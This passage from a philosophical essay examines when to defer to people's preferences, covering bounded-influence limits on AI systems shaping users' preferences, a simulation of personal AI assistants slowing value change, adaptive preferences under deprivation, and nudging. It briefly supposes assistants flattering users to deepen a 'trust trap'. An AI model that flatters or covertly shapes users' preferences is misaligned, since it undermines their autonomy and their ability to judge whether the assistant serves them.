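Designers could also leave the objective alone and limit how far a system may change people. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint of this kind, which they call *bounded influence*. Let π be the way the system behaves and π₀ a baseline to compare it with. The influence at time *t* is the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have in each case:

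Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and *d* is whatever measure of distance suits the way the designers represent preferences. The system may act only in ways that satisfy two limits:

ΣΔ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*.

*B* limits the total influence over the whole period. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any one time, no matter how slowly the gap has grown.

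In the coffee example, suppose the brother's inclination stays at 0.55 in the baseline and *B* is 1. If his sister always makes coffee, the gap is 0.045 after the first morning and 0.29 after the tenth. The running total passes 1 on the seventh morning, so she would have to start making tea by then.

The constraint doesn't address the other problem in the toy model. When she serves each drink in proportion to his inclination, his expected inclination stays at 0.55, so Δ is zero every morning and she never uses the budget. Yet he will almost certainly end up wanting only coffee or only tea. The formula compares averages, so it gives zero when an influence raises some people's inclination and lowers others' by the same amount. Measuring the distance for each possible course of events and then averaging would detect this influence.

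Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran think it should depend on the setting. It might be minimal intervention in some cases and what a human tutor would do in education. They admit that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as with addiction, discrimination and violence. If the brother would go on smoking without his sister's help, another carton uses none of the budget, while every successful effort to help him stop uses some.

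### How much preferences move on their own

A baseline is also hard to measure, because people's answers vary even when nobody is acting on them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many years of life they stood to gain. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons over about two weeks. Every session included the same six comparisons, each shown twice. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

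On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed their answers more often when there were more considerations on both sides. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, though the correlation was weak, at −0.12.

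This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers divided participants by how consistent their repeated answers were and by how stable their fitted models were. When they trained a neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both respects than for the 147 who were stable in both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse over time.

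Over the sessions, the most stable participants came to rely more heavily on what they already considered most important. This happened without a recommender system, so the same change in a recommender's users would not necessarily be entrenchment. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have been working out what they really thought. A predictor should follow the change only in the second case. Choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. The study lasted only two weeks and used laypeople who had no real kidney to allocate, so its findings may not reveal much about how people's moral views change over years.

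### Slowing down a whole society

An assistant that only slightly influences its user's values could still matter if nearly everyone had one. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model a population in which every user has a personal AI assistant. The assistant estimates the user's values and, at each step, corrects a fraction λ of the error in its estimate. The user's values move towards this estimate with strength α, and towards whichever values best suit current circumstances with strength *w*. The full model adds the influence of neighbours and some random exploration.

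Since the assistant learns from the user's past, its estimate is always slightly out of date, and so it pulls the user backwards. If the best-suited values move at a steady speed *v*, and we leave out neighbours and exploration, the user ends up trailing them by

(*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ).

Without any pull from the assistant, the lag would be *v*/*w*. The default settings make α and λ equal, which doubles the lag. If α were five times λ, the lag would be six times *v*/*w*. Only the ratio of α to λ matters, so an assistant with a lot of influence does little harm if it learns quickly.

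But the gap between the user and the assistant settles at *v*/λ regardless of how strong the pull is. A user who judges her assistant by how well it understands her would therefore see nothing wrong, even if it were holding her back a great deal. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and think flattery from the assistant would make it harder to escape.

The effect grows if public opinion also shapes the circumstances to which people adapt, for example through laws and institutions. If institutions move towards average opinion as readily as individuals adapt to their circumstances, this feedback halves the speed of social change in the model, even if the assistants exert no pull. With α equal to λ, the speed falls to a third. The researchers call this *double stagnation*.

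This argument uses simulations and equations, without data from real users. Like the coffee model, it assumes that people drift towards what someone predicts about them. Given that assumption, it is hardly surprising that change slows down. The useful part is learning what makes the slowing better or worse.

Slower change would not necessarily be bad. The model assumes that circumstances are moving in the right direction, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish helpful change from harmful change. If a society were losing its respect for human rights, assistants that held people to their earlier values might protect that respect. The remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose, *adaptive alignment*, has the same limitation. The assistant would loosen its pull whenever the user's values were far from the best-suited ones, but its designers would first need a way to estimate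 the best-suited values.

### Preventing change is also influence

Someone who defers could reply that the alternatives influence people too. If the sister hides the coffee to keep her brother's tastes balanced, or leaves the carton on the shelf so that he will stop smoking, she is shaping what he wants. Kanwal and Tran hold that influencing preferences is not bad in itself and cannot be avoided, since anyone who decides what to put in front of people makes some things easier to want. By Carroll's definition, a system influences someone whenever their preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. Keeping a man's tastes the same when they would otherwise have changed therefore counts as influence.

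Refusing to serve bad preferences can even help them spread. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a model in which people can adopt an AI system that restricts them to moral actions. Others can rely on the system's users to cooperate, so people who cooperate only when they expect cooperation in return start cooperating. But selfish people do better materially, so selfish preferences become more common over time, and in a population that starts out mixed, people eventually stop using the system. If people can refuse to deal with each other, cooperation may survive without selfish preferences spreading, but this isn't guaranteed. The result is theoretical and concerns how preferences spread through a population, not how one person's preferences change.

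The reply works against the view that influencing preferences is always wrong, but it doesn't show that all influence is equally acceptable. Franklin and colleagues separate permissible changes from manipulation partly by looking at *preference-change preferences*, people's preferences about how their preferences are formed. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that influences people don't notice interfere with their autonomy, because people then can't correctly understand why they want what they want. Learning and deliberate efforts to change oneself don't interfere in this way. By this standard, it is acceptable for the sister to stop buying tea if she tells her brother that she has stopped because he never drinks it. If she lets it run out without telling him, he may never know why he has become a coffee drinker.

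She can't tell him anything while he is away, so she would have to predict this preference too, and it can become entrenched just as easily as the others. A man who has eaten the same breakfast for ten years may come to dislike any interference with it.

Kanwal and Tran recommend that a system keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. This is good advice for breakfast, since a cupboard with both coffee and tea prevents narrowing and gives the sister better evidence about her brother's tastes. It is less helpful with cigarettes, because a man who has half given up smoking may find it much harder to stop with a carton in the house.

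## Preferences formed under deprivation

The sister's purchases can affect what her brother wants, but circumstances have often shaped a person's preferences long before anyone has to act for her. An *adaptive preference* is one that a lack of good options has helped to shape, usually under deprivation or unequal treatment.

The best-known example is the fox in the fable by Aesop and La Fontaine. He can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and insists he never wanted them. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fox against utilitarians because they would apparently have to say that he loses nothing by going without. According to Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Elster thought such preferences were distinctive because they form unconsciously when a person's options shrink. A fox who deliberately taught himself to like sweeter fruit from lower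 branches would instead be planning his own character, which is more rational.

The economist Amartya Sen wrote about people such as beggars without hope, housewives under their husbands' control, and people long out of work, who enjoy small mercies and suppress their suffering because they have to carry on. An official who measured their welfare by asking how satisfied they were might conclude that they needed little help. Begon points out that they aren't obviously deceiving themselves the way the fox in the sour grapes fable does. Many know they are suffering and try not to dwell on it.

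In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln. The kiln paid women less for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest about any of this. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma saw no point in getting upset about things that would never change and had no sense that anyone was wronging her.

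### When the prediction is right

Suppose a union official has until Friday to enter pay claims for the women at the kiln. Jayamma is away and he can't reach her. She has never complained about her wages and has always kept out of disputes, so he predicts that she would prefer that he not enter a claim for her. Suppose he is right. If he acts on that preference, she goes on earning less.

In the cigarette case, much of the worry was that the sister might guess wrong. A correct guess is more troubling in Jayamma's case, since the official can predict her preference so easily only because the injustice succeeded in shaping it. The more thoroughly women at a kiln are taught to expect low pay, the more alike their preferences become and the easier they are to predict.

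Nussbaum makes the same complaint about *subjective welfarism*, the view that all existing preferences count equally in politics and that society should make choices by adding them up. She thinks this view rules out radical criticism of unjust institutions, since it implies that Jayamma's wage should stay as it is because she has accepted it. Nussbaum rejects the opposite extreme too, *platonism*, the view that people's desires are irrelevant to what is good or just. She is discussing which principles belong in a constitution, but the official faces the same choice on a smaller scale.

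Weighting Jayamma's possible preferences by their strength doesn't solve the problem, because adaptation also makes people want things less. Suppose equal pay is worth 10 to a woman who resents her wage and 2 to a woman who has stopped thinking about it, and the trouble a claim would cause with the foreman counts as −3 for either of them. The claim is then worth 7 to the resentful woman and −1 to the adapted one. If there is an 80 per cent chance that Jayamma has adapted, the claim scores 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 and the official should enter it. At 90 per cent it scores −0.2 and he should not, even though the wage is just as unfair.

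One reply is that the official has misread Jayamma. Her silence shows at most that she preferred keeping quiet to making a protest she expected to fail. She may still prefer equal pay to unequal pay. Begon describes a disabled person who would like to go to an accessible university but decides against going because the ones on offer are unwelcoming and badly adapted. The decision is sensible and the underlying preference is good. If Jayamma is like this person, deference requires the official to enter the claim, at least if it has a fair chance of success.

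He can't tell from her silence whether she has adapted in this way. Suppose 95 per cent of women who have adapted keep quiet, as do 90 per cent of women who want equal pay but think it hopeless. If he first thought the two equally likely, her silence would raise the probability that she has adapted only from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

Still, the reply doesn't cover every case. Begon thinks a person can be so convinced that something is "not for people like them" that she wouldn't want it even if it were available. If Jayamma felt that way about equal pay, the official would have been right about what she wanted. Her preference would be objectionable because it harms her. It might also make it easier for the kiln to underpay the other women, but their complaint would be against the owner, not Jayamma.

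### What is wrong with the preference

Elster looks for the fault in how the preference arose, but his test seems to count too many preferences as faulty. People don't consciously decide to be hungry, and many drop a childhood ambition without noticing why, yet we don't distrust their appetite or their commitment to the careers they ended up in.

For judgements about well-being, Begon adopts Ben Colburn's narrower test, which is whether the real cause of a preference could still serve as the person's reason for it once she knew about it. Begon imagines a woman who gave up science because a sexist teacher had subtly undermined her. She doesn't share his view that women can't do science, so if she learned why she had given it up, she would have to find a different reason for her choice or repudiate it. If she had given up science because she lacked talent, learning this needn't trouble her.

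Jayamma passes Colburn's test because she kept quiet thinking that nothing would change, and she could say so without embarrassment. A woman who had accepted a system of sexist beliefs would pass too, because the beliefs would support one another. Begon answers that a lack of acceptable alternatives can prevent someone from deciding for herself even when she is fully aware of that lack. On that view Jayamma's preference isn't autonomous, and a person who respects only autonomous preferences, as Valdman does, need not follow it. But the fault then lies in the conditions at the kiln, and Jayamma's reasoning may be as good as anyone's.

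Nussbaum starts instead with what the preference is for. She thinks some things are so central to a human life that every government should guarantee people the opportunity to have them, whether or not they ask for it. On Begon's reading, a preference is adaptive for Nussbaum when limited options have led someone to want what she ought not to want. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, notes that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of the concept. Even so, Jayamma is an easy case for her approach. Equal treatment at work is something Jayamma should have, so her indifference to it is a bad basis for policy, however carefully she has considered the matter. The drawback is that this approach gives less weight to the views of people who thoughtfully reject something Nussbaum considers central than to the views of people who happen to agree with her.

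Serene Khader, who writes about women in poor countries, defines adaptive preferences by both their content and their origin. They are incompatible with a person's basic well-being, formed under unjust conditions, and would disappear if she had better conditions or information. This definition excludes an oppressed woman's preference for pineapple over mango, which does her no harm, and a comfortable person's taste for extreme sports, which didn't come from injustice. It includes Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay if the missing wages leave her short of necessities. It might not include the attitude of a well-paid engineer who shrugs at earning less than the men beside her. She has the same grounds for complaint as Jayamma, but her basic well-being is not at risk.

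A third approach asks what the person would want if she had better options. Terlazzo thinks people would be very unlikely to want their adaptive preferences if they considered them carefully in better circumstances. In later work she says that the alternatives must be valuable and "live", meaning that the person can picture herself taking them up, given her present values and ambitions. Some evidence suggests that Jayamma would want equal pay under such conditions. Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had been severely malnourished and had lacked reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to question how they lived. They then began demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

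But "better options" could mean many things. Jayamma might refuse promotion at a kiln where she would be the only woman giving orders, but accept it at one where several women already did. If only live options count, promotion may not count, since she couldn't imagine getting it and so never sought it. And an official who acts on what she would want elsewhere is no longer deferring to a preference she has. Grill's worry about fully informed preferences applies here too, because a Jayamma with better options may have little in common with the actual one.

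Begon concludes that no single account will do, because we use people's preferences for different purposes. A preference can be a good guide to someone's well-being and a bad guide to what she is owed. As long as the kiln won't change, Jayamma is probably better off not fretting about her wage, and a friend deciding whether to raise the subject at dinner could reasonably follow her lead. But the kiln may still owe her more money.

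Begon uses Ronald Dworkin's theory of justice to show the danger of mixing up the two purposes. Dworkin thinks the state should help people with the disadvantages they would have insured themselves against. Their entitlements therefore depend partly on their preferences, and people who have learned to expect little would lose their claim to more. For example, if people came to think mental illness wasn't worth insuring against, the state would stop taxing anyone to help those who have it.

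### Dorsey's red herring

Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), doubts that we need the concept. He argues that a preference does not lose its authority just because it is adaptive. The accounts above lend him some support, since on each of them something other than adaptation to poor options discredits the preference. If a preference is suspect because it has a hidden cause, rich people's preferences have hidden causes too. An heir may despise manual work for reasons he would be ashamed to learn. If it is suspect because it is a preference for something bad, it would be just as bad in someone who had every advantage. And plenty of people who have never lacked anything want things they would give up after thinking about them properly.

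A defender of the concept can say that it helps identify places where contentment is weaker evidence that things are going well, because complaining there is dangerous or useless. That is a good reason to ask more questions in those places, but it doesn't show that any particular person's preference should count for less.

Dorsey's conclusion helps with the pay claim. The kiln should pay men and women equally for equal work whatever Jayamma thinks, so nobody has to show that her thinking is defective before criticising the wage. The official has the narrower problem of deciding whether to act in her name, and her preferences matter to that decision even if her work at the kiln formed them.

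### Then and now

Trying to undo Jayamma's adaptation might also be bad for her. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another. Some experiences change people so much that what they have adapted to becomes better for them, as they now are, than the alternatives, even though a different change might have been better for their earlier selves. She argues that this holds on all the main theories of well-being.

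Suppose a girl wants to be a teacher, but her parents take her out of school at twelve to look after the younger children. By fifty she has raised two families, her neighbours come to her for advice, and she wouldn't trade her life for a teacher's. Sending her back to school now might make her miserable. Losing her education at twelve was still bad for her, and a different upbringing might have given her a life she valued even more. Begon makes a similar point about the woman who gave up science. After decades in another career, she may gain nothing by leaving it, even if she chose it because of a sexist teacher.

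Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, shows how much a person's rating of the same life can change when his tastes change. He considers people's preferences about which preferences to have, and scores each life from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), as judged by a person with a given set of tastes. Paul, a struggling artist, gives his present life 0.8. He gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's tastes only 0.3, because he would hate to become someone who cared nothing for art. If he did become that banker, he would give the same life 1. Neither the artist's view nor the banker's is an adequate measure of his welfare on its own.

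Voorhoeve adds that it matters how the change came about, especially whether it resulted from coercion or oppression. The would-be teacher had no say in hers. He suggests measuring welfare instead by a list of goods that people with many different views of life can recognise as valuable. This resembles Nussbaum's approach, and it would count the missed schooling as a loss even if the woman of fifty doesn't.

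Whether to act on a preference formed under deprivation may depend on the person's age. If a woman is satisfied with her household at fifty, that is a good reason to leave it as it is, but a poor reason to take her granddaughter out of school.

### Misapplying the label

People can also be too quick to doubt someone's contentment, a mistake at least as old as believing it too readily. On average, disabled people report well-being no worse than other people's, and sometimes better. Many don't want a cure, and some refuse one when doctors offer it. Non-disabled people often find this so hard to believe that researchers have named it the "disability paradox".

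The idea of adaptive preferences makes the paradox easy to explain away. If disability is a tragedy, a disabled person who says she likes her life must have talked herself into it, like the fox. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that misapplying the label "can simply entrench pre-existing biases", as Begon quotes her. Nothing a disabled woman says about her life could then count against the belief that disability is bad. If she says she is unhappy, she confirms the belief, and if she says she is happy, people take this as a sign of how badly disability has distorted her judgement.

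Refusing to defer to disabled people's preferences strengthens a prejudice that they had no part in forming and that harms them, whereas the original objection was that deference strengthens objectionable preferences. Begon calls the unjustified silencing of people who are already under-represented a serious epistemic injustice, meaning that it wrongs them in their capacity as knowers. Officials who think that disabled people can't judge their own lives may also pay for cures that few of them want and neglect the ramps and interpreters that they keep asking for.

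Barnes also thinks an approach like Nussbaum's can't avoid the problem. If bodily health and integrity are on the list of basic goods, and a physical disability means lacking one of them, then a disabled life must be worse than an otherwise similar life without the disability, and a disabled person who disagrees must be wrong. Begon doubts that the approach has to treat disability so negatively, but she accepts the wider worry that it dismisses people who sincerely dispute the list.

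Women in poor countries have faced the same treatment. Uma Narayan and other critics object to Western feminists who see these women as "dupes of patriarchy" and feel free to ignore what they want. Khader thinks it is dangerous and unwarranted to assume that people with adaptive preferences reflect on their lives less than everyone else. Jayamma, for example, put up with her wages and her husband's spending but firmly defended her bodily integrity. Anyone who took her acceptance of the wage as proof that she couldn't think for herself would have missed this.

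Begon wants to keep the concept of adaptive preferences without insulting the people who have them. Nearly everyone has some preferences whose real causes they would disown, so having them isn't a sign of unusually poor reasoning. Oppressed people are more likely to have preferences that mislead others about what they are owed, because their circumstances are worse. She argues that if we dropped the concept and took every report of satisfaction at face value, much mistreatment would go unrecognised because nobody had complained.

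### Adapted or unusual

Some women might care little about pay at any kiln, just as some people prefer free time to money. To avoid both mistakes, the official would need to know whether Jayamma has adapted to low pay or is one of these women.

Barnes suggests looking for a clear mismatch between the preference and the rest of the person's life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. A woman who says she wants to stay with a violent husband but flinches when he comes home would show such a mismatch. Begon objects that people who have absorbed milder forms of sexism may feel no distress, and that people often feel anxious about things they truly want. A new mother may be frightened most of the time and still not want to give up her baby. Jayamma doesn't seem to have been anxious about her wages, so her acceptance of them would probably count as reliable under Barnes's test.

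He could learn more from her reasons. If she said that she liked finishing early and didn't want a foreman's worries, she would be telling him something about the job, whereas if she said that women don't become foremen, she would be telling him what she had learned to expect. This evidence is limited, because someone who has lived with a restriction for long enough can usually find something good about it.

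Comparing groups also helps. Suppose 90 per cent of women at kilns with unequal pay say they don't mind it, while only 10 per cent at otherwise similar kilns with equal pay say they wouldn't mind losing it. The unequal wage would then explain most of the indifference. But if 10 women in every 100 would be indifferent anyway, they make up about one in nine of those who say they don't mind at the unequal kilns. Jayamma could be one of them, so the official could be confident about the group and still be wrong about her.

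The best evidence would come from changing the options and seeing whether the preference survives. According to Nussbaum, the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back. As with nudges, their approval afterwards might only reflect new values, but they had also learned that they had been malnourished and their conditions unhealthy, and they could now compare the two ways of living. Many people who become disabled as adults can make a similar comparison. If they say their lives are still good, it is hard to argue that they think so only because they have never known anything else.

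### Adding options and asking again

This suggests that the official could test a doubtful preference instead of obeying or overriding it. He could get the kiln to open promotion to women, make sure Jayamma knew, and ask her again after a few months. If she still didn't want to be a foreman, he would have much better evidence of what she wanted, and she could stay where she was. Nussbaum's political goal is similar, since she wants people to have the opportunity to do certain things without having to do them. On such a view, a person who is fasting is in a very different position from one who is starving, because the person fasting could choose to eat.

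Sometimes an extra option is enough. A disabled person who wants to attend an accessible university needs the university to put in lifts, and doesn't need a discussion about self-respect. Begon thinks that people whose preferences rest on causes they would disown may need deliberation, discussion and consciousness-raising as well as new options. Otherwise, a woman who believes that promotion isn't for her may never look at the notice advertising one.

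Seeing someone similar take the option first can help. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad who made videos with a group of self-employed women. Datania said when poor women saw others like them working as health workers on screen, they began to think they could learn the work too. In Terlazzo's terms, the videos made health work a live option. They also influenced what the viewers wanted, but did so openly and left them free to carry on selling vegetables.

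A new option can have drawbacks of its own. If a foreman punishes women who apply for promotion, or a husband takes any extra money his wife earns, a woman offered a promotion may turn it down for the same reasons she never asked for one. Her refusal would then be little better evidence of what she wants than her silence was. Whoever adds the option has to make it safe to accept before treating her answer as her own view.

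The official with a Friday deadline can't wait a few months. He could still enter the claim and let Jayamma withdraw it when she returns, provided that withdrawing is easy and that she won't lose the job over the claim in the meantime. If he lets the deadline pass, she can't enter a claim later, even if she has changed her mind.

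## Harmful habits

Jayamma's preferences were suspect because she had so few good options. The brother has more, since nobody makes him buy cigarettes, but he may prefer to smoke whenever a packet is in reach and also wish he didn't want to. His sister can act on his preference for smoking by buying the carton, and perhaps on his wish to lose that preference by not buying it.

### Preferences about preferences

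A *second-order preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone may prefer pop songs to opera but wish they preferred opera. The philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin used second-order preferences to explain autonomy. According to Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), accounts like theirs hold that a person's preference is autonomous if she endorses it in her second-order preferences.

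Suppose the brother is a reluctant smoker, who wants a cigarette after dinner but wishes he didn't. The shop's records for him could be identical to those for a contented smoker, who is happy to want one.

The objection that deference entrenches bad preferences applies differently depending on whether the brother is contented or reluctant. If he is contented, his sister defers to him by buying the carton, which may strengthen his habit. If he is reluctant and she follows his second-order preference, she may defer to him by not buying it, which could weaken the habit.

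But someone can want to be rid of a craving without wanting to go without while it lasts. A reluctant smoker might gladly pay £1,000 for a pill that ended his craving, and still prefer smoking to a month of withdrawal. If his sister doesn't get him the carton, he has the craving and no cigarettes. She serves his second-order preference to be rid of the craving only if going without would reduce it.

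### Five minutes online

Pettigrew discusses a milder habit. It is one o'clock, he has been working all morning, and he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He knows that once he has logged on he will want to stay for thirty, and that after logging off he will go back to his original view. If he logs on, his rankings are:

| Time | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, before logging on | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |
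| 1.05, while online | Thirty minutes | Five minutes | None |
| 1.31, afterwards | Five minutes | None | Thirty minutes |

If he never logs on, he keeps the one o'clock ranking throughout.

Suppose an office worker's colleague can switch off the wifi at 1.05. At that moment he prefers that she leave it on. Five minutes earlier he preferred that she switch it off, and within half an hour he will prefer that again. Even if she knows what he wants at every moment, she may still not know which preference to follow.

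Most people would side with the earlier ranking. One reason to do so is that he wants the thirty minutes only while he is online, and stops wanting them without having learned anything new. Pettigrew contrasts this with becoming a parent, where the new preferences last and people are less ready to favour the old ones. It isn't enough that he holds the earlier ranking at two of the three times in the table, because a man who spent ten hours a day online would hold the other ranking for most of his waking life.

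Smoking is harder to classify because each craving passes, but cravings may return several times a day for twenty years. A preference that returns so reliably is arguably a standing preference, so the sister can't dismiss it as a passing impulse.

Pettigrew could also install an app at 12.59 that logs him off after five minutes. Without it, he should not log on at all, because he can foresee that he would stay for thirty minutes, which he likes less than not logging on. If he values five minutes at 10, none at 6 and thirty at 0, the app is worth installing as long as its drawbacks for him amount to less than 4, the difference in value between five minutes and none.

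The app takes away the option the man will most want at 1.05, and many philosophers think that removing an option someone would have chosen reduces their autonomy. Pettigrew thinks the app's effect on the man's autonomy depends on whether autonomy belongs to him at 1.05 or to the whole person, and leaves that question open. The objection is weaker because the man installed the app himself. If his employer had installed it without asking, he would spend the same five minutes online but could complain that somebody else had decided for him.

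Earlier preferences should not always take priority over later ones. According to the theory of *resolute choice*, people should adopt whichever plan best satisfies their present preferences and then stick to it. Pettigrew objects that this would stop anyone from acting on new preferences, since a plan could cover a whole life. For example, a woman who planned at eighteen never to marry would have to refuse to marry a man she loved at thirty.

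Another suggestion is that the wish for thirty minutes doesn't come from his true self. This gives the expected answer, but only if we can tell which wishes do. His second-order preferences might help, since he would presumably rather be satisfied with five minutes.

Pettigrew raises two problems for using second-order preferences to settle such conflicts. They often change along with first-order ones, so that someone who now prefers to care most about his friends will, as a parent, prefer to care most about his child. It is also unclear why they should have priority, since a person can end the conflict by changing either preference. The brother could give up cigarettes or stop being ashamed of them. If a man's upbringing taught him to wish he didn't enjoy dancing, it seems much better for him to give up the wish.

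The contented smoker has no such conflict. He ranks smoking above not smoking before, during and after the cigarette, and he is glad to be someone who enjoys it. None of his preferences, at any time or level, supports leaving the carton, so his sister would have to justify leaving it by appealing to what is good for him.

### Whether people are making a mistake

Thaler and Sunstein say that their nudges help people achieve their own aims. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein gives the example of Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started and wants to quit but hasn't been able to. His government requires graphic pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. Ted can't bear to look at them, so he quits, and he is glad he did.

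Scoccia replies that smoking may be rational, and so may saving very little for old age. A contented smoker who knows the risks has good reason to enjoy smoking, and the pictures just make it less pleasant without correcting any mistake.

Supporters of nudging could say that such a person would choose differently if she had full information, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control. But as Hausman (2022) explains in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Sugden and two co-authors accuse behavioural economists of imagining a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and of trying to satisfy that agent's preferences. Sugden sees no psychological evidence that this agent exists. Someone who made no errors might still choose the salad when it was at the front of the cafeteria and the pie when that was, in which case removing her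 errors would not reveal which she truly prefers.

Sugden accepts that cases like Ted's meet Thaler and Sunstein's standard, but suspects that people seldom admit to a lack of self-control. In a test he calls preliminary, Sunstein asked roughly 200 people online whether they agreed that they had a self-control issue. Fifty-five per cent somewhat agreed and 15 per cent strongly agreed, while 22 per cent disagreed. Before answering, they read that many people believe they have such an issue, "whether large or small", with eating, smoking, drinking and saving given as examples. Someone who eats too many biscuits could truthfully say yes and still think she is right to smoke. So the result counts against Sugden's general conjecture but doesn't show which habits people consider mistakes.

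Hausman, whose definition of preference Grill adopts, agrees with Sugden about the hidden agent. He accepts that people make mistakes when they have false beliefs, like Mill's man on the unsafe bridge. Hausman's friend Mary, a borderline diabetic, ate two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and was ashamed of it the next day. Unlike Mill's man, she knew what she was eating and what it might do to her.

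Mary preferred the mousse on Tuesday and disowned that preference on Wednesday, but people's preferences often change without their having made a mistake. Hausman, for example, wants toast on some mornings and cereal on others. Mary may identify with the part of her that keeps to the diet, but Hausman thinks she could be wrong even about this, because she might really be an epicure still influenced by a strict upbringing. Psychologists have also found that people often form their preferences while choosing, so it is doubtful that they have a settled ranking to discover.

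Hausman would justify nudges without appealing to hidden preferences, by rules of thumb about what is good for people. For example, fruit is healthier than mousse, it is good to be healthier, and mousse has no other generally important advantage. These rules don't establish what is best for Mary, but he thinks they are enough to justify displaying the fruit more prominently, because anyone who wants mousse can easily take it. He considers them a questionable basis for coercion.

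Hausman's approach is more candid than claiming that every customer secretly prefers fruit, but it no longer defers to customers' preferences, since a manager who follows it promotes their health whether or not they agree with her. It also suits a cafeteria better than a family. The manager knows little about her customers, so what is good for most people may be the best guide she has, whereas the sister has known her brother all his life. If he is a contented smoker, he will also reject the claim that cigarettes have no important advantage, because he considers the pleasure one.

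In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) look for a middle position. They think people can learn what they want by trying things and noticing how they feel about the results, and that nudges may serve preferences formed in this way. For example, a would-be astronaut joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. She loves the course but keeps finding excuses to miss the gym. If missing it depresses her, becoming an astronaut may still be the right aim, and perhaps she should try swimming instead. If she doesn't mind, she may be better suited to research on the ground.

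The brother's attempts to quit would give similar evidence. If he starts smoking again after a month and feels that he has failed at something important, he probably does want to be a non-smoker. If he only feels embarrassed in front of his sister, he may have been trying to please her. Addiction makes this evidence harder to interpret because withdrawal can make even a determined quitter miserable at first. His feelings in the first week are therefore a poor guide to how he would feel about not smoking in a year.

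### £140 or £200 a month

The same dispute arises over saving for retirement, where no craving is involved. The employee in the earlier pension example pays in £140 a month and has never thought about how much her old age matters to her. Another employee may have thought about it and *discount* the future, giving her later happiness less weight than her present happiness. Pettigrew asks whether her employer may nudge her to pay £200, using a version of the example that he credits to Lecouteux.

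The extra £60 would bring her more happiness in retirement, when she will be poorer, than it does now. Say it is worth 6 to her now and 10 in thirty years. If she gave both times equal weight, she would pay £200. If she discounts by 3 per cent a year, the later benefit counts for only 10 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4, so she stays at £140. She would be indifferent between the two amounts if she discounted by about 1.7 per cent a year.

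Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test is whether she would approve of the nudge afterwards if she were free of irrational ways of thinking. If discounting her own future is irrational, we have to imagine her without that habit, and she approves, but if it is rational, she keeps the habit and doesn't approve. The verdict therefore depends on whether discounting is rational, even when nothing about her changes. Philosophers and economists disagree about that, and about how much discounting is too much.

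Pettigrew asks whether the test should use the official's theory of rationality or the employee's. If it uses the official's, he can treat a disagreement about how much old age matters as an error in her reasoning. If it uses hers, and she believes discounting is reasonable, he can't call her decision a mistake on that ground.

Pettigrew rejects settling the question by asking her when she is seventy, because this would justify nearly any sacrifice that benefits her older self. A woman of seventy may be glad that she took no holidays in her thirties, but that doesn't mean reason required her to stay at home.

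Some people who save too little want to save more. Sunstein describes Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got round to it. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she stays in and is very glad. We can approve of this without a theory of discounting, because Edna had already decided to join. She is like the reluctant smoker, unlike an employee who discounts the future and, like the contented smoker, doesn't want to change.

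Hausman thinks many other employees have no fixed preference between retirement plans and form one when they see the paperwork. The default influences what they want, and they may be just as satisfied with either default. An employer that enrols everyone may be helping Edna, overruling the woman who discounts (unless she takes the trouble to opt out), and shaping the preferences of a third person who had none. The employer couldn't distinguish these three cases using payroll figures alone.

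### What smokers say and what they sign

Surveys suggest that most smokers want to quit. Babb, Malarcher and colleagues (2017), in *Quitting Smoking Among Adults*, reported that 68 per cent of American adults who smoked in 2015 wanted to stop. About 55 per cent had tried in the past year, and about 7 per cent had recently succeeded. A sister who knows only that her brother smokes should guess that he would like to quit.

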